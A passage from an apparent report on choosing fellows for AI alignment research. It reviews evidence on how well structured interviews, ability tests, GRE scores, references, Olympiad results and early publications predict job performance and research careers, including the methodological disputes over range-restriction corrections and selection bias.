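This correction treats disagreement between raters as random error. If two alignment mentors disagree because they want different kinds of research, the corrected figure is the correlation with a blend of their criteria that neither of them uses.

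### What the hiring studies found

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring methods in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. They treated cognitive ability as the central predictor and estimated how much each other method added to it. By 2023 the paper had more than 6,500 citations. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the meta-analyses and arrived at lower validity estimates for most methods, typically by 0.10 to 0.20.

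| Predictor of overall job performance | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Range covering the middle 80% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
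| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.40 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The biographical questionnaires ask about past experiences, and employers score each answer by how well earlier employees who gave it performed. Some of the changes in the table come from Sackett and colleagues having newer data, not from range restriction.

The revision matters most for unstructured interviews. In the earlier example of 100 places and 2,000 applicants, the 1998 estimate implies that people chosen this way perform 0.78 standard deviations above the average applicant, while the 2022 estimate implies 0.39. For structured interviews, the advantage falls from 1.05 to 0.87, which is still large.

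The last column matters as much as the averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the validity of structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, so a particular employer's interviews may predict performance much better or worse than the average. They say this may be because "structured interview" covers many different procedures, some employers take more care over them than others, and studies differ in what they count as performance. An employer worried about ending up with low validity might prefer the biographical questionnaire, whose validity is slightly lower on average but doesn't fall as low. But building one requires a large sample of past employees with known outcomes, which no alignment fellowship has.

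The estimate for cognitive ability has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, which rose to 0.22 after corrections. Nearly all of that increase could come from the correction for noisy ratings, since a reliability of 0.60 is enough to raise 0.16 to 0.21. An earlier version of the analysis gave a corrected figure of 0.23, which moved ability tests from fifth to twelfth place among the predictors that Sackett and colleagues compared. The researchers suggested that factory jobs dominated the older studies, and that employers now count teamwork and other social behavior as part of performance.

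Using several methods together makes up for much of the loss. Two predictors with validities of 0.42 and 0.38 that correlate at 0.3 with each other have a joint validity of about 0.50 when weighted equally, because each measures something the other misses. Sackett and colleagues calculated joint validity for all combinations of up to five predictors: ability tests, structured interviews, biographical questionnaires, conscientiousness tests, and integrity tests. The average was 0.51 with the older estimates and 0.47 with the new ones. These figures combine average correlations from many separate studies, so an employer that used all five predictors might do better or worse.

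The ability test contributes much less to such a package than psychologists once thought. With a sixth predictor added, a test of judgment in described work situations, leaving out the ability test lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but lowers it only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), which covers the same six methods, concludes that excluding ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all. Leaving them out also makes hiring rates more equal, because ability tests have the largest average gap between Black and white test takers in the data Sackett and colleagues compiled.

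### The dispute over the corrections

In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare the scores with the job performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees. Correcting for range restriction requires the standard deviation of scores among applicants and among those hired. A predictive study provides both, but a concurrent study lacks the first because it has no applicants. For decades, meta-analysts took the average restriction from the studies that reported it and applied it to every study in the meta-analysis.

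About 80% of the studies were concurrent, and Sackett and colleagues argue that the correction was far too large for those. In a concurrent study, the employer almost never used the test being studied to hire people, so scores on it are restricted only to the extent that it correlates with whatever the employer did use. If an employer hired the top 10% of applicants on some other measure, the standard deviation of test scores would fall by 11% if the measure and the test correlated at 0.5, and by 43% if they correlated at 0.9. Sackett and colleagues think 0.5 is roughly the upper limit for correlations between different kinds of predictor, and that the effect becomes serious only from about 0.7. Where they had no sound basis for estimating the restriction, they made no correction and accepted that the result would be a little low.

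One of the journal's reviewers began a report with "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago". Some practitioners were relieved, because they had never managed to reproduce the old figures in their own companies.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, which reanalyzed the 2022 tables. They found it plausible that the original basis for hiring correlates with the test at up to 0.90, and they cited studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer. They also argued that the method Sackett's group used to correct for indirect restriction understates the problem. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they favor correcting whenever the information exists, but that the original studies seldom report how employees were hired and the severe cases their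 critics describe are uncommon.

Defenders of ability tests say the information needed to correct for range restriction does exist for those tests. Most of the evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US employment offices used to guide job seekers. *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) reports that 88% of the studies behind the 2022 estimate for ability used this battery, and that the battery's manual lists the standard deviation for every sample. Hunter had compared these standard deviations with that of the whole working population and found them about a third smaller (a ratio of 0.67). Sackett's group considered that much restriction implausible for concurrent studies and made no correction. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that Hunter measured the restriction, whatever its cause, and that an estimate chosen to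 be conservative is biased by definition.

Putting that ratio into the simple formula above raises the 2022 estimate from 0.31 to 0.44. In earlier research, the working population was about 10% more varied than the applicants for any one job, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 0.40. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer a correction designed for indirect restriction, which would give a higher figure. Part of the remaining gap from Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 arises because their estimate was for jobs of medium complexity, while the 2022 one mixes all levels.

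If concurrent studies suffer less range restriction than predictive ones, their uncorrected correlations should be higher. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports that a large 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs found correlations of 0.21 in concurrent studies and 0.23 in predictive ones. That counts against Sackett's group, though not decisively. Employees who take a test for a study may try less hard than applicants who want a job, which would lower the concurrent figure and could hide a difference. Restriction also varies by type of test. Oh and colleagues put the typical ratio of standard deviations at around 0.70 for ability tests and above 0.90 for personality tests, so a blanket decision not to correct would understate the validity of ability tests most.

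Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that people are sorted by ability even where no employer gives a test. Schools and interviews do some of the sorting, and people also drift towards jobs that match what they can do. This is probably true, but for a fellowship it supports a smaller correction for range restriction, because much the same sorting has shaped the pool before anyone applies. A validity corrected to the entire workforce would overstate what the fellowship's test can add among people who already have the mathematics and programming to consider applying.

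Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) continued the exchange in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, which proposed a different set of methodological choices. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, identify two main complaints in that paper. One is that the 2022 ranking compares estimates corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones, and the other is that it compares traits with methods. Cognitive ability is a trait, while an interview is a method that may partly measure it. Job knowledge tests may also partly measure ability, with which they correlate at about 0.50 in data that Cucina and Hayes reanalyzed. An employer that replaces an ability test with either method may therefore still be selecting partly on ability.

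Fine (2025) made a direct comparison with an unrestricted group of applicants, which both sides mostly lacked. The study used the same assessment and criterion with about 5,800 existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions. The validities did not differ significantly between the two groups, and correcting the existing consumers' figures for range restriction would probably have produced overestimates. This favors Sackett's group, but the people were consumers rather than employees, and one assessment can't settle the question for ability tests.

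Structured interviews rank near the top on both sides' figures, and above unstructured ones. The main disagreement is about ability tests, whose estimated correlation with job performance ranges from 0.22 to about 0.5. If 100 people were chosen from 2,000 applicants by test score, their expected performance would exceed the average applicant's by 0.45 standard deviations at the low estimate and by just over 1 at the high one. The higher estimates depend on large corrections that extrapolate to the whole workforce, so the lower half of the range seems the safer guide when applicants have already selected themselves.

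### How far this carries over to research

Almost all of these estimates use the same criterion, a supervisor's rating of how well someone does an ordinary job. Cucina and Hayes found that only 4% of the General Aptitude Test Battery studies involved work that required a college or advanced degree. Kulikowski and others argue that ability matters more as jobs become more complex, which would mean these studies understate how well ability predicts performance in research. But research applicants have a narrow range of ability, which makes ability less predictive among them.

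How performance is measured can matter more than which test is used. In data that Cucina and Hayes present, one family of reasoning tests had a corrected validity of 0.27 for supervisors' ratings and 0.60 for both job simulations and performance in training. In another set of studies, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with ratings, after correction only for noise in the performance measures. Supervisors' ratings had an uncorrected correlation of just 0.20 with the work simulations, so the two measure largely different things.

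Researchers disagree about why ratings behave this way. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, estimate that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings concerns the person rated. On that basis, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of all the variation but 16% of the variation that concerns the person. A reply, *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, objects to this way of reporting results and defends the usual correlations. Sackett and colleagues explain the gap differently. They argue that people show the most they can do in a hands-on test with someone watching, while ratings reflect what they typically do over months, when effort also counts. Cucina and Hayes doubt that this distinction explains much, since people who take such tests for research may not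 be trying their hardest either.

Fellowships usually judge success by mentor evaluations, which are a form of supervisor rating. If they resemble other supervisor ratings, ability tests will predict them weakly, even if the tests predict well who can solve a hard technical problem. But a fellowship is also a form of training, and Sackett and colleagues still consider cognitive ability the best available predictor for long, expensive training. They noted in 2023 that nobody had yet rechecked the training figures for overcorrection.

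Work samples suit applicants who already know the work, and many early researchers do not. If a doctoral student in machine learning and a physicist who read about the field last month do the same interpretability task, their scores will partly reflect the student's head start. Nanda's twelve-hour task differs from the work samples in the table because it leaves some time for learning, so the 0.33 may not apply to it. Structured interviews and biographical questionnaires can be adapted for beginners by leaving out questions specific to the job, but Sackett and colleagues could not tell from the literature whether the adapted versions predict performance as well.

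*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that structured interviews work when their questions draw on the same skills that the employer later rates, not just because they are structured. This match is much more likely when somebody has first analyzed what the job requires. A mentor who wants fast experiments on language models can do that analysis for one stream, but a programme choosing for alignment as a whole would need its mentors to agree on what the job is.

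## How well tests, grades and references predict research in established fields

Doctoral programmes resemble research fellowships more than ordinary employers do. They use test scores, grades and references to choose people early in their careers. The people making these choices mostly agree on what a good physicist or economist does. Success in a doctorate can mean high course grades, a finished degree or published research, and a test that predicts grades fairly well may barely predict publications.

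### Admission tests

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a standardized test that many American graduate schools have used for admission. Its general test measures skills including verbal and quantitative reasoning, and separate subject tests cover knowledge of a field such as physics or psychology. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled 1,753 samples covering 82,659 graduate students. It corrected test validities for range restriction and for noise in grades and faculty ratings, but not for noise in the other criteria.

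| Criterion | Verbal test | Quantitative test | Subject test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Number of papers | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | no data |
| Citations | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | no data |

The faculty ratings covered research ability, professional work, potential or overall performance, so they are the closest measure here to a fellowship mentor's evaluation. Correlations with these ratings also depend most on the corrections. The quantitative test's correlation with ratings was 0.25 before correction and 0.47 after, while its uncorrected correlation with papers was 0.08. The drop from ratings to papers therefore exists without the corrections, though they make it look larger.

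Kuncel and colleagues expected some of this. The GRE measures what people can do when they try, whereas finishing a degree also takes persistence and some luck, and publishing takes an interest in research and patience with journals. Counting papers early in a career also misses those still under review.

In the earlier example of 100 places and 2,000 applicants, a validity of 0.11 puts the chosen group 0.23 standard deviations above the average applicant. The group would include about 8 of the 100 best applicants, compared with 5 in a lottery. The 0.11 is itself uncertain, because most of the data on papers, and all the data on citations, came from a single 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships.

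The subject tests did better in every row, probably because they measure knowledge that students later use. But creating a subject test requires people in the field to agree on what students should know. Alignment could have a subject test for machine learning, but hardly one for the whole field.

A later meta-analysis, *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2024), found that GRE scores predicted 4% of the variance in overall graduate grades (a correlation of 0.20) and 2.25% across all outcomes (0.15). The correlation with grades is close to what the 2001 meta-analysis found before its corrections (0.23 for the verbal test and 0.21 for the quantitative one), though the later paper sounds much more negative.

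Several biomedical programmes have checked their own students and found no link between GRE scores and published papers. In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) studied 683 students at Vanderbilt University. With other admissions information held constant, GRE scores didn't usefully predict who graduated, published more first-author papers or won a grant. In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall and colleagues (2017) found no link between GRE scores and first-author papers at the University of North Carolina, where a typical entering class has 80 to 90 students.

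These results are more consistent with the meta-analysis than they appear. If the true correlation among admitted students is 0.08, a study of 683 people has a slightly better than even chance of detecting it, and a study of 250 has about one chance in four. For an admissions committee, the practical conclusion is much the same whether the correlation is 0.08 or zero, because a correlation of 0.08 barely distinguishes among students already admitted.

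Defenders of the GRE reply that such studies can't show how low scorers would do, because selective programmes admit so few of them. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* makes this argument about a study of science and engineering students at four state universities. Men who left their programmes averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative test, compared with 723 for men who finished, but almost nobody had a low score.

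Evidence from another Vanderbilt programme nearly answers this objection. The programme admitted students without looking at their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) found no association between these scores and success. But the study had only 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.37. A 1993 study of a psychology programme that also ignored the GRE found that scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses on statistics, assessment and research methods. This is strong evidence that the GRE predicts coursework, but it doesn't show whether the GRE predicts research.

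### The dispute over physics doctorates

Physicists have mostly debated how well admission criteria predict who finishes a PhD. Miller and colleagues (2019) reported in *Science Advances* that typical criteria limit access for underrepresented groups but fail to predict completion. Their sample included 2,315 US students, about 70% of whom finished, and students from other countries, who made up about 40% of the total. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of finishing when the others are held fixed. The factors included undergraduate grades, percentile scores on the verbal, quantitative and physics GREs, demographic characteristics, and which of three rank bands the student's doctoral programme was in.

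Weissman (2019), a physicist at the University of Illinois, argued in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* that the analysis hid the test's predictive power. He took no position on whether departments should use the test. Two of his complaints matter most for anyone who studies selection.

One problem is that the tests overlap. Scores on the quantitative and physics GREs correlated at 0.55 in this sample. Weissman compares using both to predicting height from the sizes of a person's left and right shoes. Either shoe is enough, so the regression can't show how much weight each deserves, and a careless reader might wrongly discard both. When Weissman combined the two scores, using the published coefficients and a correlation released later, the effect was about 4.5 times its standard error. Among US students, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score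 roughly doubled the odds of finishing, which is about the same as going from a 60% to a 75% chance. Undergraduate grades had a slightly smaller effect.

The effect was almost the same size for US women, but there were fewer of them, so the estimate was only 1.5 times its standard error. Miller and colleagues had treated results like this as showing no difference in completion. For the quantitative test alone, their estimate for US women was larger than their statistically significant estimate for everyone.

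Weissman's other main objection is to adjusting for programme rank. Like the fellows in the earlier example who were admitted for either coding or ideas, students with low scores in a top department usually have other strengths, such as excellent letters or research experience. The regression didn't include those strengths, so they mask whatever disadvantage the low scores represent. Weissman calculates that if a department weighs test scores and other strengths equally, and the two are unrelated among applicants, admitting the better half creates a correlation of −0.47 between them in the admitted group.

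Adjusting for rank would be right if top departments make it easier to finish, since the test's estimated effect would otherwise include the department's help. Miller and colleagues had raised this possibility, but Weissman found no evidence for it in their paper and thought their results suggested selection instead.

In their reply, by Weissman's account, Miller and colleagues conceded that adjusting for programme rank could introduce bias, but defended the adjustment because different kinds of programme have different needs. They then replaced the three bands with a separate adjustment for every programme, which Weissman argues makes the bias worse. They also dropped the quantitative test and kept the physics test, which was the weaker predictor but still only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Weissman answered that if programmes' needs differ, the regression should let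 the effect of the scores vary between programmes, and Miller and colleagues had reported that such differences were insignificant. They still had not published the model without programme rank.

Weissman also proposed an experiment in which volunteer departments would be randomly assigned to use or ignore the GRE for a year and then switch. Miller and colleagues objected that relying on volunteers would bias the results and that the money would be better spent on reforms. Weissman is right that random assignment makes the comparison fair among the departments that volunteer, although other departments might get different results.

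The argument about overlapping tests is hard to answer because it uses Miller and colleagues' own numbers. Nobody can say how much of the tests' effect the adjustment for rank hid without seeing a model that omits it. Still, the effect Weissman recovered is modest, a correlation of roughly 0.13 with finishing the PhD, which is almost the same as the 0.14 that the 2001 meta-analysis found before corrections. Weissman also calls finishing, the criterion both sides were arguing about, a crude stand-in for scientific productivity.

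### References and research experience

There is much less research on letters of recommendation than on tests. In a 2014 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, most analyses pooled only five or six studies, and the largest pooled 16. According to Landers (2014), in *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?*, letters predicted later performance weakly and generally added little to test scores and grades. They did slightly improve predictions of who would finish a graduate degree. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones think this is because finishing depends more on motivation, which a referee may have seen but a test doesn't measure.

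It isn't surprising that letters predict weakly, since applicants choose people who like them, people with nothing good to write often decline, and a letter's content may depend more on the writer's personality than on the applicant's ability. The studies had to turn letters into numbers, which committees seldom do. Landers suspects that a committee reading letters for a general impression would lose even the small gain, and recommends scoring each letter on a fixed scale and averaging the scores with the rest of the application.

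Hall and colleagues, however, found that students at North Carolina who went on to publish several first-author papers had received better ratings from their referees than students who published none. Undergraduate grades, faculty interviews and the amount of research experience before the doctorate made no detectable difference. Perhaps referees who supervised the earlier research know how good it was, which a count of months doesn't show. But the study covered only one programme, whose students had probably needed research experience to get in, so experience could still help tell applicants apart. A fellowship that wants to use past research would do better to ask what the applicant contributed than how long they spent on it.

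The largest study of references comes from economics. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one leading doctoral programme, with about 20,000 letters. Referees also rated each applicant's academic performance, intellectual potential, research potential and writing on a five-point scale. The researchers combined these ratings with features of the letters into one score, and the GRE results into another. They chose the weights that best predicted admission to a top-ten programme, so neither score was designed to forecast research.

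Jobs five to six years later were known for 2,456 of these applicants, only 52 of whom had become assistant professors at top-ten departments. An applicant whose reference score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of getting such a job, and the equivalent figure for the GRE score was 1.8. Adjusting for the applicant's undergraduate college and doctoral programme reduced these figures to 1.4 and 1.3, and only the reference score remained statistically significant. Because this analysis adjusts for programme rank, as the physics analysis did, it may understate how well both scores predict these jobs.

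The references predicted applicants' jobs even though referees often disagreed sharply about the same applicant. Referees who had written for at least two people in the data separated strong applicants from weak ones more clearly than those who had written for only one. This supports the hiring managers who told MATS that praise means more when they can compare it with the same referee's other letters. But the referees who wrote more letters were also more eminent. Of those with five or more letters, 54% ranked in the top tenth of a widely used list of research economists, compared with 12% of those with one. The study can't fully separate the effect of a referee's practice at comparing students from the effect of eminence, or from the tendency of better applicants to find such referees.

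### Economics from application to career

Economics should be a favorable case for prediction, because economists agree unusually well about which departments and journals are best. In *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (2007), Athey, Katz and colleagues followed 1,029 students who entered five top American departments in the 1990s. For three of the departments, they also had the admissions committee's rankings of the students.

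Committees' rankings of students predicted coursework well. A student ranked 30 places higher than another got first-year grades about 7 percentiles higher, even with GRE scores and background held constant, and was 4.5 percentage points more likely to finish. But the rankings did not significantly predict the quality of a student's first job, even when they were the only predictor in the model. Athey and colleagues questioned using such rankings to award fellowships.

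First-year grades did predict jobs. Students 20 percentiles higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 12 percentage points more likely to finish and 9.5 points more likely to get a job at a top-20 department. About a fifth of students got such a job. Departments therefore learned something from a year of seeing students do demanding work that they had not learned from the application files. The grades may partly have caused the success, though, since students who start well gain confidence and impress the professors who will later recommend them. Even with grades included, all the predictors together explained at most 12% of the variation in job placement.

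The committees' failure to predict jobs may partly reflect range restriction, since the average student in these departments had scored at the 93rd percentile on the quantitative GRE. In *The Search for Economics Talent*, the economists Grove and Wu largely avoided this problem by following all 344 applicants to one top-five department in 1989, including those it rejected. Two committee members had rated most of the applicants from 0 to 9. By 2006, 66% had a doctorate in economics or a related field.

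In this wider group, the ratings predicted later success. An applicant one standard deviation higher on the combined rating was 16 percentage points more likely to finish a doctorate. Among those who finished and had complete files, an applicant rated one standard deviation higher was 15 points more likely to publish at least one refereed article and 9 points more likely to publish in one of four leading journals. Only 18% of these graduates published in any of the four. The ratings also helped decide who attended a top department, so some of the later success may be due to the department's training, contacts or reputation.

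Grove and Wu's statistical model, which used test scores, the prominence of referees and background facts, fitted the outcomes slightly better than the committee's ratings alone. Adding the ratings to the model improved the fit further, so the committee seems to have noticed something in the transcripts and letters that the other variables didn't capture. Grove and Wu fitted the model to the same people it was predicting, which gave it an advantage over the committee. Even so, the result is consistent with collecting human judgments as scores and combining them with a formula.

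Having a well-known economist as a referee raised the chance of publishing at all by 23 percentage points. Grove and Wu knew who wrote the letters but not what was in them. The signal worked badly for applicants educated abroad. Among applicants who later published in the four leading journals, 80% of the US-educated had a prominent or active researcher as a referee, compared with 20% of the foreign-educated.

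In Athey and colleagues' data, students with undergraduate degrees from top universities and liberal arts colleges were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely than others to get a top-20 job, before controlling for first-year grades. Grove and Wu found that attending such colleges had no detectable effect on finishing or publishing. The samples differ, so the discrepancy could be chance, but it could also mean that hiring committees give prestigious degrees more weight than their link to research performance justifies. A fellowship that counts jobs at well-known organisations as success also risks overvaluing prestige.

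Even economics departments that can choose the strongest applicants produce few productive researchers. Conley and Onder (2014), in *The research productivity of new PhDs in economics*, studied graduates of North American PhD programmes from 1986 to 2000. They measured each graduate's publications in equivalent papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, so an article in a minor journal counted as a small fraction of a paper. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of a top-ten department had the equivalent of fewer than 0.03 papers. Only the top 10 to 20% of a typical class were likely to build a record that could earn tenure at a medium-level research university, according to a passage quoted in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*.

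Some of these people never wanted a research career. Only about half the students in Athey and colleagues' sample took academic jobs. A low score also doesn't always mean no publications, since 70% of Grove and Wu's doctorates eventually published something. But the differences within departments were large compared with those between them. Ranked by research output at year six, the graduate at the 85th percentile of Carnegie Mellon's classes had published more than the graduate at the same percentile from Chicago, Pennsylvania, Stanford or Berkeley. Nobody knows at admission where a student will fall in that ranking. A fellowship that chose as well as the best economics departments should therefore expect a few fellows to produce most of its research, and shouldn't assume that it can identify them in advance.

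## How far early success forecasts a research career

The economics committees forecast careers from applications that most people wrote in their twenties. Other researchers have looked at exceptional test and competition scores in childhood, or at whether a scientist's first papers predict the later ones. Some concluded that talent shows early and others that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people, though these conclusions can both be true.

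### Teenage scores and later research

In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the early 1970s, psychologists in the United States gave a college entrance test to children of about 12 or 13 and followed the top scorers for decades. Unlike an ordinary school test, it was hard enough to separate these children from one another. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents and more often got tenure at leading universities. This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. The result is less surprising given how widely ability varies within the top 1%. On a bell curve, a one-in-10,000 scorer is as far above the cutoff for the top 1% as that cutoff is above the 82nd percentile.

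The International Mathematical Olympiad is closer to research. Each country sends up to six school students, who attempt six new problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. About 22% of participants earned a mathematics doctorate, so someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean was about 50% more likely than average to earn one. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

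The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. Gold medalists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from a top-ten department. That ratio is imprecise because only about 0.2% of the Olympiad participants, roughly ten people, won a Fields Medal. A high score might also help a career directly, for example by getting someone into a better university. *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, makes a similar case for science Olympiads, which produce only about 1,000 medalists a year.

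Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than participants from high-income countries with the same score, and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the participants from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Participants from middle-income countries fell in between. The explanation could be weaker universities, a need to earn money sooner, or less interest in mathematics for its own sake. Medalists from poorer countries were no more likely than those from richer countries to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

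This means that a publication list understates some applicants' ability more than others'. The Olympiad score lets selectors compare applicants on equal terms, but only if those applicants got to compete. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medalists.

### Early stars and adult stars

A review published in *Science* in December 2025 seems to contradict all this. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. They concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people, and that among the best adults, the very best had done worse than their peers when young.

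The total is less impressive than it looks because about three quarters of the people in it seem to come from a single study of scientists, film directors and artists. That study examined what they worked on before their most successful periods and included nothing about their childhoods. The evidence on whether early and adult stars are the same people comes from studies of athletes, chess players, students and high earners, not scientists.

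To measure the overlap, Güllich and colleagues needed two figures: the share of early stars who became adult stars (A), and the share of adult stars who had been early stars (B). Their formula simplifies to:

overlap = 1 / (1/A + 1/B − 1)

Among athletes, 18% of those who competed internationally as juniors later did so as seniors, and 28% of the international seniors had been international juniors. The overlap between the two groups, meaning the number of people in both divided by the number in either, is therefore about 12%. Güllich and colleagues describe this as nearly 90% different people. They found a similar overlap between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and between top secondary school students and top university students.

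The measure makes forecasts look bad even when they are good, especially if the two groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their thirties are 99% different people. If every one of those children had become a top earner, the two groups would still have been 80% different, because the second group is five times as large. If ability had nothing to do with earnings, they would have been just over 99% different. The earnings result is therefore poor, but it should be judged on a scale from 80 to 99, not from 0 to 100. Salary is also an odd measure of success for children who may have become mathematicians.

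### Whether selection explains the reversal

Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the laureates' early work had less citation impact. German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than winners of the country's highest science award, and they took longer to get their first professorship. The laureates also had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science. Similarly, world-class athletes improved more slowly at first than national-class athletes and practiced more in other sports.

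Critics suspected that the pattern came from how the sample was chosen. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a short blog post, asked whether the review was "conditioning on a collider" and remarked that short players do well in the NBA. A collider is something affected by two or more causes, like admission to the imaginary fellowship, which added coding and idea scores. A short person reaches the NBA only with extraordinary skill, so height can seem unimportant among NBA players even though it greatly helps people get into the league.

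Michel Nivard argued that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite mechanically reverses the relationship. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes his critique.

The correlation between early and adult performance in an elite sample depends on how people are selected into it. In a simple model where the two correlate at 0.5 across everyone, the correlation falls to 0.23 among the top 10% on adult performance alone. It becomes negative only if early success also counts towards selection. Among the top 10% on the sum of the two, for example, it is −0.33.

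Some of the comparisons in the review probably involve the second kind of selection. Scientists nominate people whose reputations have grown over decades, and early success helps build a reputation. A national prize may also favor people who rose fast. Many of the losing nominees and national prizewinners could therefore be people whose strong start made up for slightly weaker best work. This explanation doesn't fit the chess comparison well, because world rankings depend only on current results. But that comparison included just 15 players who had reached the top three and 9 who had ranked fourth to tenth. The top-three players were less likely to have become grandmasters by age 14, but the difference was 0.56 standard deviations, only about 1.3 times the standard error for groups that small.

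The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors. The result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection can also create false trade-offs, such as one between early specialization and breadth.

Güllich and colleagues rejected range restriction and regression to the mean as statistical explanations because neither would make the relationship negative. They are right about the simple versions of both. But they did not answer the objection that early success is one of several factors that affect who gets into an elite sample. This selection probably explains part of the negative relationship, and nobody has shown how much of that relationship would remain without it.

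This dispute matters less for choosing early-career researchers than it may seem. In studies covering more than a million participants, Güllich and colleagues found that among young people and adults below the top level, those who perform better early also tend to perform better later. Fellowships choose from this wider group, since not all applicants will reach the top. Güllich and colleagues advise looking for people whose early performance is above average but not the best, which applies a pattern found among the most eminent people to everyone else. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*, a page for parents and coaches, agrees that the overlap between top early performers and top adult performers is small, but states that a negative correlation within an elite doesn't show that early success hurts anyone.

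### What a first paper reveals

Some applicants to a research fellowship have already published a paper or two. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues estimated how much can be learned about scientists from their papers. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and they measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

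Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but only because they write more papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same as before. Papers also didn't get steadily better leading up to the most-cited one, or stay better after it.

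This doesn't mean that all scientists are equally likely to succeed. If they were, those who wrote more papers would have bigger hits simply from having more chances, and the data didn't fit that model. Sinatra and colleagues proposed this one instead:

citations of a paper = Q × p

- Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career.
- p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and follows the same distribution for everyone.

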